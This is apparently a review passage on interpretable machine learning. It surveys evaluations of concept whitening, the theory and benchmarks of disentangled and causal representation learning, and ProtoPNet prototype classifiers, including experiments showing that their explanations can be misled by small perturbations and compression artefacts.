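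Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues checked the scores on artificial data with five correlated yes-or-no concepts. In a pure version, each unit took a random value between 0.95 and 1 if its concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 if it was absent. In an impure version, they divided each range into 16 slices and used the choice of slice to record which of the other four concepts were present. The two versions looked identical when the values were rounded to 0 or 1, but in the impure version the exact value of a single unit revealed all five concepts. The oracle score rose from 4.7 per cent in the pure version to 22.6 per cent in the impure one, and the niche score rose from 66.3 to 72.4 per cent. Of four established measures of disentanglement, three showed no significant change and the fourth changed by half a point. The pure version's niche score of 66.3 per cent presumably reflects the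 correlations between the concepts, which the oracle score subtracts but the niche score does not.

They then tested concept whitening alongside other methods on data with known underlying factors, including computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. All the methods had about the same task accuracy. Concept bottleneck models, which learn to predict the concept labels directly, had the purest individual representations. When each channel's map was reduced to a single number, concept whitening's representations were at least as impure as those of methods that received no concept labels. Keeping the whole map made them even more impure, which is consistent with the objection that a map can hold more information than its score shows. On the niche score, methods with concept labels did better as a group than unsupervised disentanglement methods.

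This is the most damaging independent result for concept whitening. It is compatible with the high AUCs of 2020, because an axis can rank images of its own concept above other images and still carry information about other concepts that a non-linear predictor can extract. Correlation between concepts doesn't explain the result, since the methods ranked in the same order when the concepts were independent. One likely cause is that the alignment objective doesn't penalize axes for responding to other concepts. The test images were much simpler than photographs, so the problem could be larger or smaller in a large scene classifier.

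The two scores can miss a concept predictor that relies on the wrong part of a picture. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found that, on pictures of two objects, both scores indicated no impurity even in models whose concept predictions depended on regions unrelated to the concept. The scores compare predictions with true labels, and a predictor can get the label right for the wrong reason. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* still used both scores in 2026.

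### Skin lesions with many concepts per picture

The original method works best when each example picture shows one concept, but a skin lesion often shows several, and existing datasets rarely mark where each one is. In *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Hou, Xu and Chen (2024) trained a separate classifier on labels for whole images and used it to estimate which region of each image showed each concept. Their method computes the rotation from those regions only.

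Hou and colleagues aligned 12 concepts, including typical and atypical versions of the skin's pigment network, on Derm7pt, a set of about 1,000 images. On a second set, SkinCon, they aligned the 22 concepts that had at least 50 example images. Both numbers exceed the nine concepts in the 2020 tests. They report that their method beat an ordinary ResNet in accuracy on both datasets, and on Derm7pt also in F1, a score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The other interpretable methods in the comparison, including the original concept whitening, did worse than the ordinary network. This is weak evidence against the claim that the original layer doesn't reduce performance.

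In the conference's published reviews of the paper, one reviewer doubted that the differences were significant. The Derm7pt test set had about 150 images, so each image accounts for about two-thirds of a percentage point, and the results come from three random runs. Another reviewer objected that clinical concepts are related and that an orthogonal matrix doesn't account for this. Hou and colleagues replied that they wanted each concept to have exactly one axis, and that they planned to try a nearly orthogonal matrix. A third reviewer pointed out that the estimated regions come from a black-box classifier. If the classifier picks the wrong region, the rotation will align the concept's axis with whatever that region contains.

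### Molecules and crystals

Proietti and colleagues adapted concept whitening to graph neural networks for drug discovery. These networks represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds and update each atom's activations using those of its neighbours. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) describes the goal as making components of the latent space represent molecular properties, to give chemists a starting point for inspecting the network.

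*Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* builds on existing code to test concept whitening on delafossites, which are crystals made of two metals and an element such as oxygen or sulphur. The task was to sort 33,520 computed structures by which of three ways their layers were stacked, using three angles between atoms as the concepts. Accuracy was 84.94 per cent with concept whitening and 85.58 per cent with batch normalisation.

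The researchers then disturbed the training and concluded that whitening makes the network more robust. With extreme noise in the concept values, accuracy fell to about 72 per cent with whitening and 68 per cent without it. Wrong labels hurt both networks equally. Some of the other comparisons look unstable. The batch-normalised network scored about 82 per cent with 1 per cent of the data, 79 per cent with half and 82 per cent with three quarters. More data should not make a classifier worse. The same network's accuracy also fell to about 68 per cent when the concept loss had a weight of only 0.0001, although it should then have behaved almost like an ordinary classifier. Differences of a few points may therefore be variation between training runs.

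A second task was to predict whether a compound is non-magnetic, ferromagnetic or antiferromagnetic, with nine concepts such as electron counts and the strength of magnetic coupling between atoms. Test accuracy was 82.6 per cent. A classifier that always answered "non-magnetic" would do about as well, because non-magnetic structures make up between 73 and 91 per cent of each stacking type.

The study assesses the concepts with R², the share of a concept's variation that an axis accounts for. R² was about 0.6 for the electron counts, with signs of overfitting, and 0.4 to 0.5 for the best coupling concepts. The study describes R² as a measure of how strongly any axis tracks the concept, so a high value does not show that the concept lies on its assigned axis. The network also has a separate output trained to predict the concepts, which Chen and colleagues deliberately left out of their design.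 Some of the concept information may come from training that output rather than from the whitening layer.

### Whitened axes in image-text models

Researchers have also studied when whitening alone, without any concept examples, gives axes worth naming. CLIP models, which match pictures with captions, have one encoder for images and another for text. They score a pair by the inner product of the encoders' normalised outputs. Applying the same rotation to both outputs leaves every score unchanged, so the individual axes are arbitrary. Zhao and Li (2026) prove in *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* that a suitable whitening determines the axes up to their order and sign.

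Whitened data stay white under any rotation, so ordinary whitening alone would not fix the axes. Zhao and Li give one encoder an identity covariance matrix and require the other's to be diagonal, with its entries in decreasing order. If those entries are 4 and 1, rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give a matrix with rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5), which is not diagonal, so the rule excludes the rotation. If the entries are 2 and 2, every rotation leaves the matrix unchanged and the axes remain arbitrary. The proof therefore requires a gap between successive entries, and small gaps make the axes hard to estimate. In simulations with 3,200 samples, the average error was 0.04 when the smallest gap was 0.90 and 0.25 when it was 0.23.

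Zhao and Li tested pretrained CLIP models on small photographs from 49 classes of animals, plants, vehicles and household objects. Together, the six leading axes explained the difference between natural and man-made things with an R² of 0.90 after whitening, compared with 0.48 in the ordinary embedding. For the difference between animate things and everything else, R² rose only from 0.88 to 0.92. One whitened axis separated animals from flowers and fruit, and another picked out vehicles.

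The theorem guarantees that two people who whiten the same model will find the same axes if the gaps are large enough. It does not guarantee that the axes are meaningful, because they follow the structure of the matching task, which need not match human concepts. Zhao and Li named their axes afterwards, from the classes that scored highest. Concept whitening instead names its axes from the start, but an axis may not represent the concept it is named after.

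## Disentangled representations and the limit on learning them without labels

In a disentangled representation, each axis tracks a single underlying factor of variation in the data, such as an object's size, colour or position. Researchers try to learn these representations without the labelled examples that concept whitening uses to choose its rotation.

The approach assumes that one process chose a value for every factor and another turned those values into a picture. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulator that draws a small green apple. If the simulator chooses size and colour independently, it will also draw small red apples and big green ones. A network given only the pictures has to recover one axis for size and another for colour. If this worked, an axis might reveal a factor that nobody had thought to label.

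### The variational autoencoder

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses a picture x into a short list of numbers z, the latent variables, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of the picture from z. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder instead outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent variable, and the decoder receives a random draw from the normal distribution with those values.

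Training rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises each latent variable whose distribution departs from a standard normal, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For one latent variable it equals

½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

If the encoder outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every picture, the penalty is zero, but the variable is pure noise and gives the decoder no information about the picture. If it outputs μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 for some picture, the decoder receives a fairly precise value, and the penalty is 3.8. Training therefore favours using a latent variable only where it improves the reconstruction by more than the penalty it adds. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) counts a latent variable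 as informative if its average penalty exceeds a threshold.

### What a larger β does

The β-VAE multiplies the penalty by an adjustable number β. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for picture x, p(z) is the standard normal distribution over all the latent variables, and p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder gives to the original picture. The first term measures the quality of the reconstruction. Setting β to 1 gives an ordinary VAE.

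*Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) explains the effect of β by splitting the KL penalty, averaged over the data, into two parts:

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z) is the distribution of the latent variables over the whole dataset. The latent variables are independent under p(z), so q(z) can match p(z) only if they are also independent across the dataset. A larger β pushes them harder towards independence, but it also penalises I(x; z), the mutual information between picture and latent variables, which measures how much z reveals about x. The network then stores less about each picture, losing fine detail first, which is why the reconstructions look blurred. If β is too large, z no longer contains enough information to recover the factors.

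Higgins and colleagues compared the two models on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. In the ordinary VAE, changing the latent variable for head direction also changed the person's expression, glasses and apparent gender. With β at 250, the β-VAE had separate variables for head direction, expression and hairstyle. On pictures of chairs, with β at 5, it learned variables for the width of the chair and the style of its legs, which the dataset did not label. No value of β is correct in general, so Higgins and colleagues recommend choosing it with a disentanglement metric or by looking at the pictures. A person with some idea of the factors is therefore still involved, although the training itself uses no labels.

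Two later methods, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, try to obtain independence without the blur. They keep the ordinary VAE objective and add a penalty on the total correlation alone:

KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) × q(z₂) × … × q(z_d))

This is zero exactly when the d latent variables are independent. For two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.51. Because the additional penalty does not include I(x; z), it does not directly discourage the network from storing detail.

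### Measuring disentanglement

The axes of a representation can be independent without being meaningful. Higgins and colleagues note that principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the uncorrelated directions of greatest variance, produces axes that generally don't match the underlying factors. A test of disentanglement therefore has to compare the latent variables with the true factors.

The mutual information gap (MIG) is based on the two latent variables that carry the most information about each factor. The gap for a factor is the difference between those two amounts of information, divided by the factor's entropy (the information needed to specify its value), and the MIG is the average gap over all factors. Suppose pictures show objects in four equally common sizes, so size has an entropy of 2 bits. If z₁ carries 1.6 bits about size and z₂ carries 0.4, the gap for size is (1.6 −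 0.4)/2 = 0.6. Suppose the objects also come in two equally common colours, so colour has an entropy of 1 bit, and z₁ and z₃ each carry 0.5 bits about it. The gap for colour is then zero, and the MIG is 0.3.

MIG mainly measures whether a single latent variable captures each factor, so it can miss a variable that mixes several factors. If z₁ took a different value for each of the eight combinations of size and colour, and the other variables carried no information, the MIG would be a perfect 1 even though z₁ mixed both factors. Another common score, DCI disentanglement, detects this mixing by training a predictor for every factor and checking whether each latent variable is important for predicting only one of them.

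### The impossibility theorem

In the β-VAE's objective, nothing obvious favours the true factors over other independent axes. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is a problem for every method that learns from unlabelled data alone. Their argument has four premises:

1. There are at least two factors, and they are statistically independent.
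2. The learner sees pictures but never the values of the factors.
3. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one of its coordinates.
4. Any function from factors to pictures might have produced the data.

They show that when the factors are independent, infinitely many one-to-one functions mix them completely but leave their joint distribution unchanged. "Completely" means that every output depends on every input almost everywhere.

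The simplest such function is a rotation. Let size s and brightness b be independent standard normal variables, measured from their averages, and let g(s, b) be the picture they produce. Now define

u = (s − b)/√2 and v = (s + b)/√2

The joint density of s and b depends only on s² + b². Since u² + v² equals s² + b², the variables u and v are independent standard normals too. A different generator can start from u and v, undo the rotation and draw the same pictures:

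g′(u, v) = g((u + v)/√2, (v − u)/√2)

The two generators produce every picture with the same probability. The factors are size and brightness in the first generator, and u and v in the second, where raising v makes an object larger and brighter and raising u makes it larger and darker. A method that outputs s and b has disentangled the factors of the first generator but not those of the second, because raising u alone by 1 raises s by 0.71 and lowers b by 0.71. The method receives identical data in both cases, so it must fail in at least one. An infinite supply of pictures would not help, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out.

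In the earlier seaplane example, the same rotation left a classifier's score unchanged. Here it leaves the data themselves unchanged.

Normal distributions are an easy case because they look the same from every angle. If both factors are uniform between 0 and 1, their values fill a square, and rotating the square gives a different shape. The theorem still holds because it allows curved functions. One can convert each uniform value to the matching value of a standard normal, rotate the pair, and convert back. The pair (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0), then (0.71, 0.71) and finally (0.76, 0.76). Applying this procedure to every point fills the original square as evenly as before, but each new coordinate depends on both old ones.

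The theorem does not rule out success on a particular dataset. Real pictures don't come from arbitrary functions, and a method may happen to favour the structure they have. Its success would then depend on whether this preference, called an inductive bias, suits the data. The proof covers only independent factors, although *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer journal version, predicts a similar result for dependent ones.

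### A study of 12,000 models

To test how well existing methods work in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained six of them, including the β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, on seven datasets of simple objects. They gave every method the same network architecture and ten latent variables. They tried six strengths of each method's penalty and repeated every combination with 50 random seeds, which determine the initial weights and other random choices in training. This produced more than 12,000 models, which they scored on six metrics.

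No method was consistently best. The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in the scores on average, and method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent. The remaining 41 per cent was due to the random seed. In many cases the seed affected the score enough for a run with a poor setting to beat one with a good setting.

It is also hard to recognise a good run without labels. Locatello and colleagues compared the disentanglement scores with quantities that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, and found no clear pattern. They also tested whether good settings transfer, by selecting the best setting with one seed and comparing it with a randomly chosen model on another seed. On the same dataset and metric, the selected setting did at least as well in 80.7 per cent of trials. This fell to 59.3 per cent on a different dataset, and to 54.9 per cent, little better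 than chance, when the metric also differed.

The learned encoding still depends on the random seed. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) trained every model with ten seeds and found that encodings differed markedly between seeds in both ordinary VAEs and β-VAEs. For each family of models, it reports only the seed with the lowest reconstruction error, and it acknowledges that this is the best case. Given the earlier results, low reconstruction error is also a doubtful way to find the most disentangled run.

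Researchers usually take the encoder's means as the representation, although the decoder receives noisy samples. Stronger penalties generally made the samples less correlated but the means more correlated. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlation between the means directly.

Locatello and colleagues also tested the claim that disentangled representations make later learning easier. They trained classifiers to predict the true factors from the representation. Higher disentanglement scores went with better predictions on dSprites (a set of simple flat shapes) and its variants, but the relation was weaker or absent on some other datasets. To measure how much data a classifier needed, they divided its accuracy after 100 examples by its accuracy after 10,000. More disentangled models did not reliably have a higher ratio. This is weak evidence against disentanglement itself, because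 few of the models were well disentangled, and the study did not test whether people found the representations easier to understand.

### Choosing a useful bias

A method can favour some axes over others through its architecture or its training objective. The β-VAE seems to do this by accident. In *From Core to Detail*, Galperin and Köthe (2026) cite work suggesting that its training tends towards decoders in which each latent variable changes the image in a direction at right angles to the others, and they make this preference explicit.

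In the example of size and brightness, suppose that a small step in s moves the picture three units in one direction of pixel space, and an equal step in b moves it one unit in a perpendicular direction. A step in u then moves the picture by (3, −1)/√2 and a step in v by (3, 1)/√2. Their inner product is (9 − 1)/2 = 4 instead of zero, so the requirement of right angles excludes the rotated axes. If size and brightness moved the picture equally far, the inner product would be zero and the requirement would not exclude them. Similarly, Zhao and Li's whitening of image-text models does not fix the axes when two of its variances are equal.

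Galperin and Köthe use a normalising flow, an invertible network with as many latent variables as there are numbers in the picture. They add to its objective a multiple of

log‖J₁‖ + log‖J₂‖ + … + log‖J_D‖ − log|J|

where J_i is the direction in which latent variable i changes the picture, D is the number of variables and |J| is the volume that all the directions span. The penalty is zero only when every pair of directions is at right angles. It would be ln(5/3), or 0.51, for the rotated axes in the example and zero for the original ones.

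They compared runs with different seeds on CelebA photographs reduced to 28 by 28 pixels. They counted a feature as stable if the squared cosine between its directions in two runs averaged at least 0.5. Their flows reproduced 121 features between runs, FactorVAE about 16 and the β-VAE about 10. A flow without the penalty reproduced none. Some stable features corresponded to recognisable properties, such as head pose or gaze direction.

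The result is a substantial improvement in repeatability, but it doesn't show that the features are the true factors. PCA reproduced 653 features on the same photographs, because its components are orthogonal and reproducible by construction. On dSprites and Shapes3D, two computer-generated datasets with known factors, the setting that gave 121 stable features had MIG scores of only 0.14 and 0.15, while the best VAE scored 0.26 and 0.35. The flow had the highest DCI score on Shapes3D, though, at 0.52. Galperin and Köthe say they aim for features that recur across runs because nobody knows the true factors behind natural images.

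### Pairs of pictures

Weak supervision provides information about the factors without giving their values. Suppose a researcher has pairs of pictures and knows that each pair differs in only a few factors. If only size increases, by one unit, the true coordinates move from (0, 0) to (1, 0), while the rotated ones move to (0.71, 0.71). A method that minimizes the number of changed coordinates will select the true axes over the rotated ones.

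The pairs help only if the factors change separately. If brightness rises with size in every pair, a single axis for both still fits the data as well as separate axes for size and brightness. Someone must also be able to collect such pairs, for example by filming a moving object or controlling the process that makes the pictures.

For many real datasets neither option is available. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) addresses this by training a weakly supervised model, Ada-GVAE, on synthetic pictures with known factors and then transferring it to real microscope images. It reports good disentanglement without labelling the factors in the real images. The method assumes that the factors in the synthetic pictures also matter in the real ones, which is more plausible for texture and scale than for the features that distinguish one species or cell type from another.

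### When theory guarantees the right axes

Independent component analysis (ICA) studies when independent sources can be recovered from their mixtures. If the mixing is linear and the sources are not normally distributed, they can be recovered up to their order and scale. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that the sources generally cannot be recovered if the mixing is non-linear, a result close to that of Locatello and colleagues. Later theorems guarantee recovery in the non-linear case under additional assumptions.

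One such assumption is that we also observe a variable that changes how the factors vary. Suppose some of the pictures are taken by day, when size has a variance of 4 and brightness a variance of 1, and the rest at night, when these values are swapped. Within each period, size and brightness are independent. The covariance of the rotated variables u and v is half the difference between the two variances, which is 1.5 by day and −1.5 at night. These cancel over equal numbers of day and night pictures, but looking at each period separately reveals that u and v are correlated. The theorems require the factors to be independent within each period and to vary in sufficiently different ways between periods.

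*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) lists other routes to a guarantee. Some theorems use structure in time. Others assume that the mechanisms connecting the variables are sparse, or restrict the class of models that might have produced the data. Each drops the premise that any generator is possible or the premise that the learner sees only unlabelled pictures.

Causal representation learning also allows the factors to influence one another, so independence no longer serves as a guide. It relies on other kinds of evidence:

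| Method | Data it needs | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Pictures from separate interventions on every factor | Linear causal relations with Gaussian noise; no noise in how factors produce pictures |
| Multiview | Several kinds of measurement that share some factors | Each measurement is an invertible function of its factors |
| CITRIS | Sequences in time, with a record of which factor was changed | Factors affect each other only from one time step to the next |

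The multiview method has a weaker guarantee than the others. It recovers the block of factors that two measurements share, but not necessarily a separate axis for each factor within the block.

No theorem can determine what counts as a factor. Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit in which temperature, resistance, current and voltage can all be measured. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A representation of just temperature and current therefore contains the same information as one of all four, and which is better depends on what a person wants to know.

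### A test with real light

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tested the three causal methods on a physical experiment. A camera photographs a light source through two rotating polarisers, filters whose relative angle controls how much light passes. The five factors, which the researchers set themselves, are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarisers. An ordinary network trained with labels could recover these factors from the pictures. The researchers also built a simulator that produced noise-free versions of the same data.

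The researchers scored the contrastive method with the mean correlation coefficient, which matches each learned variable with one factor and averages the strength of the correlations. The score was 0.891 on the simulated pictures and 0.285 on the real ones. They attribute the failure on real pictures to noise from the camera and light source, which the simulator lacked and the method does not allow for.

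The multiview method recovered the colours but not the polariser angles, even when one of its measurements was a sensor reading almost identical to the angle. CITRIS did poorly throughout. Its learned variables explained on average 9 per cent of the variance of the factors assigned to them on real data, and 12 per cent on simulated data. Since there were also failures on simulated data, real-world complications can't be the only cause. Gamella and colleagues suspect a combination of wrong assumptions and difficulties in training.

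A method that fails such a simple experiment will probably fail on harder problems, but a method that passed might still fail elsewhere. The experiment also covers only one method from each family.

### Harder images and unreliable scores

Methods without labels have improved, though their scores drop on more realistic images. In *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad (2026) compared five methods on several datasets, including Shapes3D, which contains computer-generated scenes with a single simple object, and the version of MPI3D with complex real-world shapes. VQ-VAE, QLAE and their own method, HRR, restrict parts of the representation to a finite set of learned values. HRR attaches each of these values to a fixed random vector as a tag and adds the results. The table gives averages over five seeds. Explicitness measures how easily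 a simple predictor can recover the factors, and higher scores are better.

| Method | DCI, Shapes3D | DCI, MPI3D | Explicitness, Shapes3D | Explicitness, MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.71 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| QLAE | 0.76 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| HRR | 0.88 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

On MPI3D, the three methods with finite sets of values retain most of the information about the factors, but their latent variables are far from pure. Velasquez Olivera and colleagues chose the best settings for each method separately on each dataset, with two seeds per setting. Someone with a new, unlabelled dataset could not use disentanglement scores to choose settings.

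The scores can be too high or too low. Joshi and colleagues constructed artificial representations whose quality they knew and found that every metric they examined failed in at least one common situation. The mean correlation coefficient rises when factors are correlated. For example, if size (s) and brightness (b) have a correlation of 0.9, a representation that outputs 2s + b and s + 2b scores 0.99, although both variables mix the factors. DCI disentanglement can give a perfect score to a representation that has lost nine of ten factors, because it only measures whether each remaining variable encodes a single factor. Part of the drop between Shapes3D and MPI3D could therefore come from how the metric responds to harder data.

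Natural photographs usually have no true factor values to compare against. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) reports the FactorVAE score and DCI on its synthetic datasets and adds CelebA, whose labels describe visible attributes of faces, as its real-world example. *CausalVerse* (2025) describes a general dilemma between realism and precise evaluation, and offers detailed simulations with known causes as a compromise. The simulations' realism makes them a harder test than coloured shapes, but they cannot reproduce every kind of noise in a physical measurement, and such noise caused the contrastive method to fail in the light experiment.

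The loss in image quality depends on the method. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) explains that β-VAEs lose quality because their objective forces all the information through a bottleneck, which a larger β makes narrower. Galperin and Köthe's flow needs no such bottleneck during training. It fit unseen photographs best at the same penalty strength that gave the most stable features, though much stronger penalties made the fit worse. When it kept at least 100 features, it reconstructed noisy faces better than autoencoders trained for that purpose. Its main drawback was computation, since each training step took 2.5 times as long as for a plain flow. The method also has trouble with data that fall into separate classes, a problem CelebA avoids because it contains only faces.

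Losses in classification accuracy are harder to establish. In the microscopy work, the disentangled model was significantly more accurate when it received features from a large pretrained network instead of raw images. Each latent variable then summarises features that the pretrained network learned without any constraint on their meaning, so the accuracy comes partly from a network that is still hard to interpret.

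Researchers who use disentanglement to control image generation are more optimistic. *The 1st International Workshop on Disentangled Representation Learning for Controllable Generation (DRL4Real)* (2025) reports significant progress from synthetic benchmarks towards realistic applications. Imperfect disentanglement is less of a problem in generation, because a person can move a control, look at the new picture and discard the control if it changes several things at once. But someone who uses an axis to explain a prediction needs it to mean the same thing for every input, including inputs nobody has checked.

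## Prototype classification and the doubts about its explanations

Prototype networks explain a decision by comparing the input with examples. A prototype is a stored vector, usually tied to part of a training picture, and the network classifies a new picture by how closely its parts match the prototypes of each class. The axes of the latent space need no meaning, so the design avoids the main problem of disentangled representations. It relies instead on distances, so patches that are close in the latent space should look alike to a person.

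Most later work builds on ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. (The first author is not the Chen who led the work on concept whitening, but Rudin worked on both.) An earlier network by Li and colleagues stored whole pictures as prototypes and needed a decoder to display them, but the decoder failed to produce realistic images when trained on photographs. ProtoPNet instead stores parts of pictures and displays each one as a patch of a training photograph.

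### From a picture to a class score

ProtoPNet starts with an ordinary convolutional network, which turns a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid. Each position in the grid holds a patch feature, a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers depending on the version. A prototype is a vector of the same length. In the main experiment, each of 200 bird species had ten prototypes, 2,000 in total.

The network computes the squared distance d² between each prototype and each of the 49 patch features, then converts it into a similarity:

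log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε))

The constant ε keeps the similarity finite when the match is perfect. With ε = 0.0001, a patch at d² = 0 scores 9.21 and a patch at d² = 1 scores 0.69. Only the highest of the 49 similarities counts, so a prototype can match anywhere in the picture. For each class, the last layer multiplies the similarities by that class's weights and adds up the results.

Suppose a classifier has to choose between two species of sparrow, with two prototypes each, and a new picture gives these values:

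| Prototype | Smallest d² | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow, head | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Clay-coloured sparrow, wing | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| Brewer's sparrow, head | 0.25 | 1.61 |
| Brewer's sparrow, wing | 0.05 | 3.04 |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for the other, the scores are

clay-coloured: 4.61 + 2.40 − 0.5 × (1.61 + 3.04) = 4.68

Brewer's: 1.61 + 3.04 − 0.5 × (4.61 + 2.40) = 1.15

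Converting the scores into probabilities in the usual way gives the clay-coloured sparrow 97 per cent. A person can see from the table that the wing looked more like a Brewer's sparrow but the head outweighed it.

For each match, ProtoPNet shows the prototype's training patch beside the matching region of the new picture. It finds the region by enlarging the 7-by-7 grid of similarities to the size of the picture and drawing the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5 per cent of values. In one of Chen, Li and colleagues' examples, a picture of a red-bellied woodpecker matched a head prototype of that species with a similarity of 6.499 and a wing prototype with 4.392.

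The logarithm makes the similarity very steep near a perfect match. Reducing d² from 1 to 0.5 raises the similarity by 0.41, but reducing d² from 0.01 to 0 raises it by 4.61. A tiny shift in a patch feature can therefore greatly change the explanation.

### Three stages of training

The first stage adjusts the convolutional weights and the prototypes while the last layer stays fixed at weights of 1 and −0.5. The loss adds two terms to the classification error, the cluster cost and the separation cost. For each training picture, the cluster cost is the smallest d² between any of its patches and any prototype of the correct class. The separation cost is minus the smallest d² between any of its patches and any prototype of the other classes. If the picture in the example were a training picture of a clay-coloured sparrow, it would contribute 0.01 to the cluster cost and −0.05 to the separation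 cost.

Minimising the cluster cost pulls at least one patch towards a prototype of the right species, and minimising the separation cost pushes all patches away from the prototypes of other species. Neither term requires the ten prototypes of a species to differ from each other or to match body parts that a person would pick out.

The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch feature from the training pictures of its class, so every prototype is exactly the vector the network computes for some real patch. The network uses this vector in its calculation, whereas a nearest patch found for an ordinary network after training would only be an illustration.

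Projection could change the predictions, but Chen, Li and colleagues prove that it can't change a correct one if the prototypes move only a little and the leading class is far enough ahead. The guarantee is narrow. With ten prototypes per class, the theorem's limit on how much each class score can change is at least 10 × ln 2, or 6.9, so the guarantee covers only pictures whose top two class scores are at least 13.9 apart. The theorem also assumes that the weights between each prototype and the other classes are 0.

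The third stage retrains only the last layer's weights, with a penalty that drives the negative ones towards zero. This makes the network rely less on reasoning of the form "it is a Brewer's sparrow because it doesn't look like a clay-coloured one". In the example, setting those weights to zero changes the scores to 7.00 and 4.65 and lowers the probability of a clay-coloured sparrow to 91 per cent.

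### Accuracy on birds and cars

Chen, Li and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on cropped photographs of the 200 species (the CUB-200-2011 dataset) and compared them with the same convolutional networks without a prototype layer. The figures are percentages of test photographs classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Base network | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
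| VGG19 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| ResNet34 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| ResNet152 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| DenseNet121 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| DenseNet161 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

The largest loss of accuracy was 3.5 points, and the two VGG networks improved. Adding the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 per cent but tripled the number of prototypes the explanation has to cover. On photographs of 196 car models, single ProtoPNets came within 3 points of their ordinary counterparts. A combination of three reached 91.4 per cent, compared with 92.8 for the best competing network that Chen, Li and colleagues cite.

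These results are now mainly of historical interest because the base networks are old, but they established that a prototype layer need not reduce accuracy much. The evidence for the explanations was much weaker. Chen, Li and colleagues gave examples in which the patches nearest to a prototype shared a recognisable feature, such as the yellow wing stripe of a golden-winged warbler, but they chose not to measure interpretability.

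### Patches that are close only to the network

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) state in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet's explanation requires the model to score two patches as similar if and only if they look similar to a person. The team tested each direction of this condition separately.

The first experiment started with a correctly classified picture and one of its strongest prototypes, such as a bird's head. It then searched for a small change to the pixels that would lower the similarity at the head and raise it somewhere else, such as the stomach. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 255, which is too little for people to notice. The search moved at least one of the top five prototypes to a new place in 99.5 per cent of 200 pictures with a ResNet-18 base and 93.0 per cent with ResNet-34. In the published examples, the predicted species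 stayed correct while the explanation matched a head to a stomach.

Such noise does not arise by chance, so the experiment shows that the explanation can fail, but not that it often does. The second experiment used a more ordinary disturbance, JPEG compression. Hoffmann and colleagues chose half of the species at random and saved the training pictures of those species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves faint artefacts. They tested the networks on pictures compressed the same way, and then on the originals.

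| Accuracy on | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures compressed as in training | 80.19 | 82.14 | 81.08 |
| Original pictures | 44.75 | 46.12 | 49.60 |

The networks had learned to use the artefacts as a clue to the species. This probably also explains why ResNet-18 scored higher here than the 75.75 per cent it reached when no pictures were compressed. When Hoffmann and colleagues removed the artefacts from a test picture, its similarities to the leading prototypes dropped sharply, although the two versions looked almost the same to a person. The explanations had shown sensible matches between parts of birds and gave no sign that compression mattered. A displayed match shows which patches the network compares, but not which property of the patches makes their similarity high.

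Hoffmann and colleagues also tried two remedies. Training on pictures with deliberately harmful noise cut the first attack's success rate to 34.0 per cent for ResNet-18 and 27.0 per cent for ResNet-34, but accuracy on clean pictures fell by about 20 points. Compressing random pictures of every species during training worked better against the second problem. Accuracy on original pictures returned to 76–78 per cent, and the similarities became more stable, though not completely. This remedy requires knowing in advance that compression is a problem.

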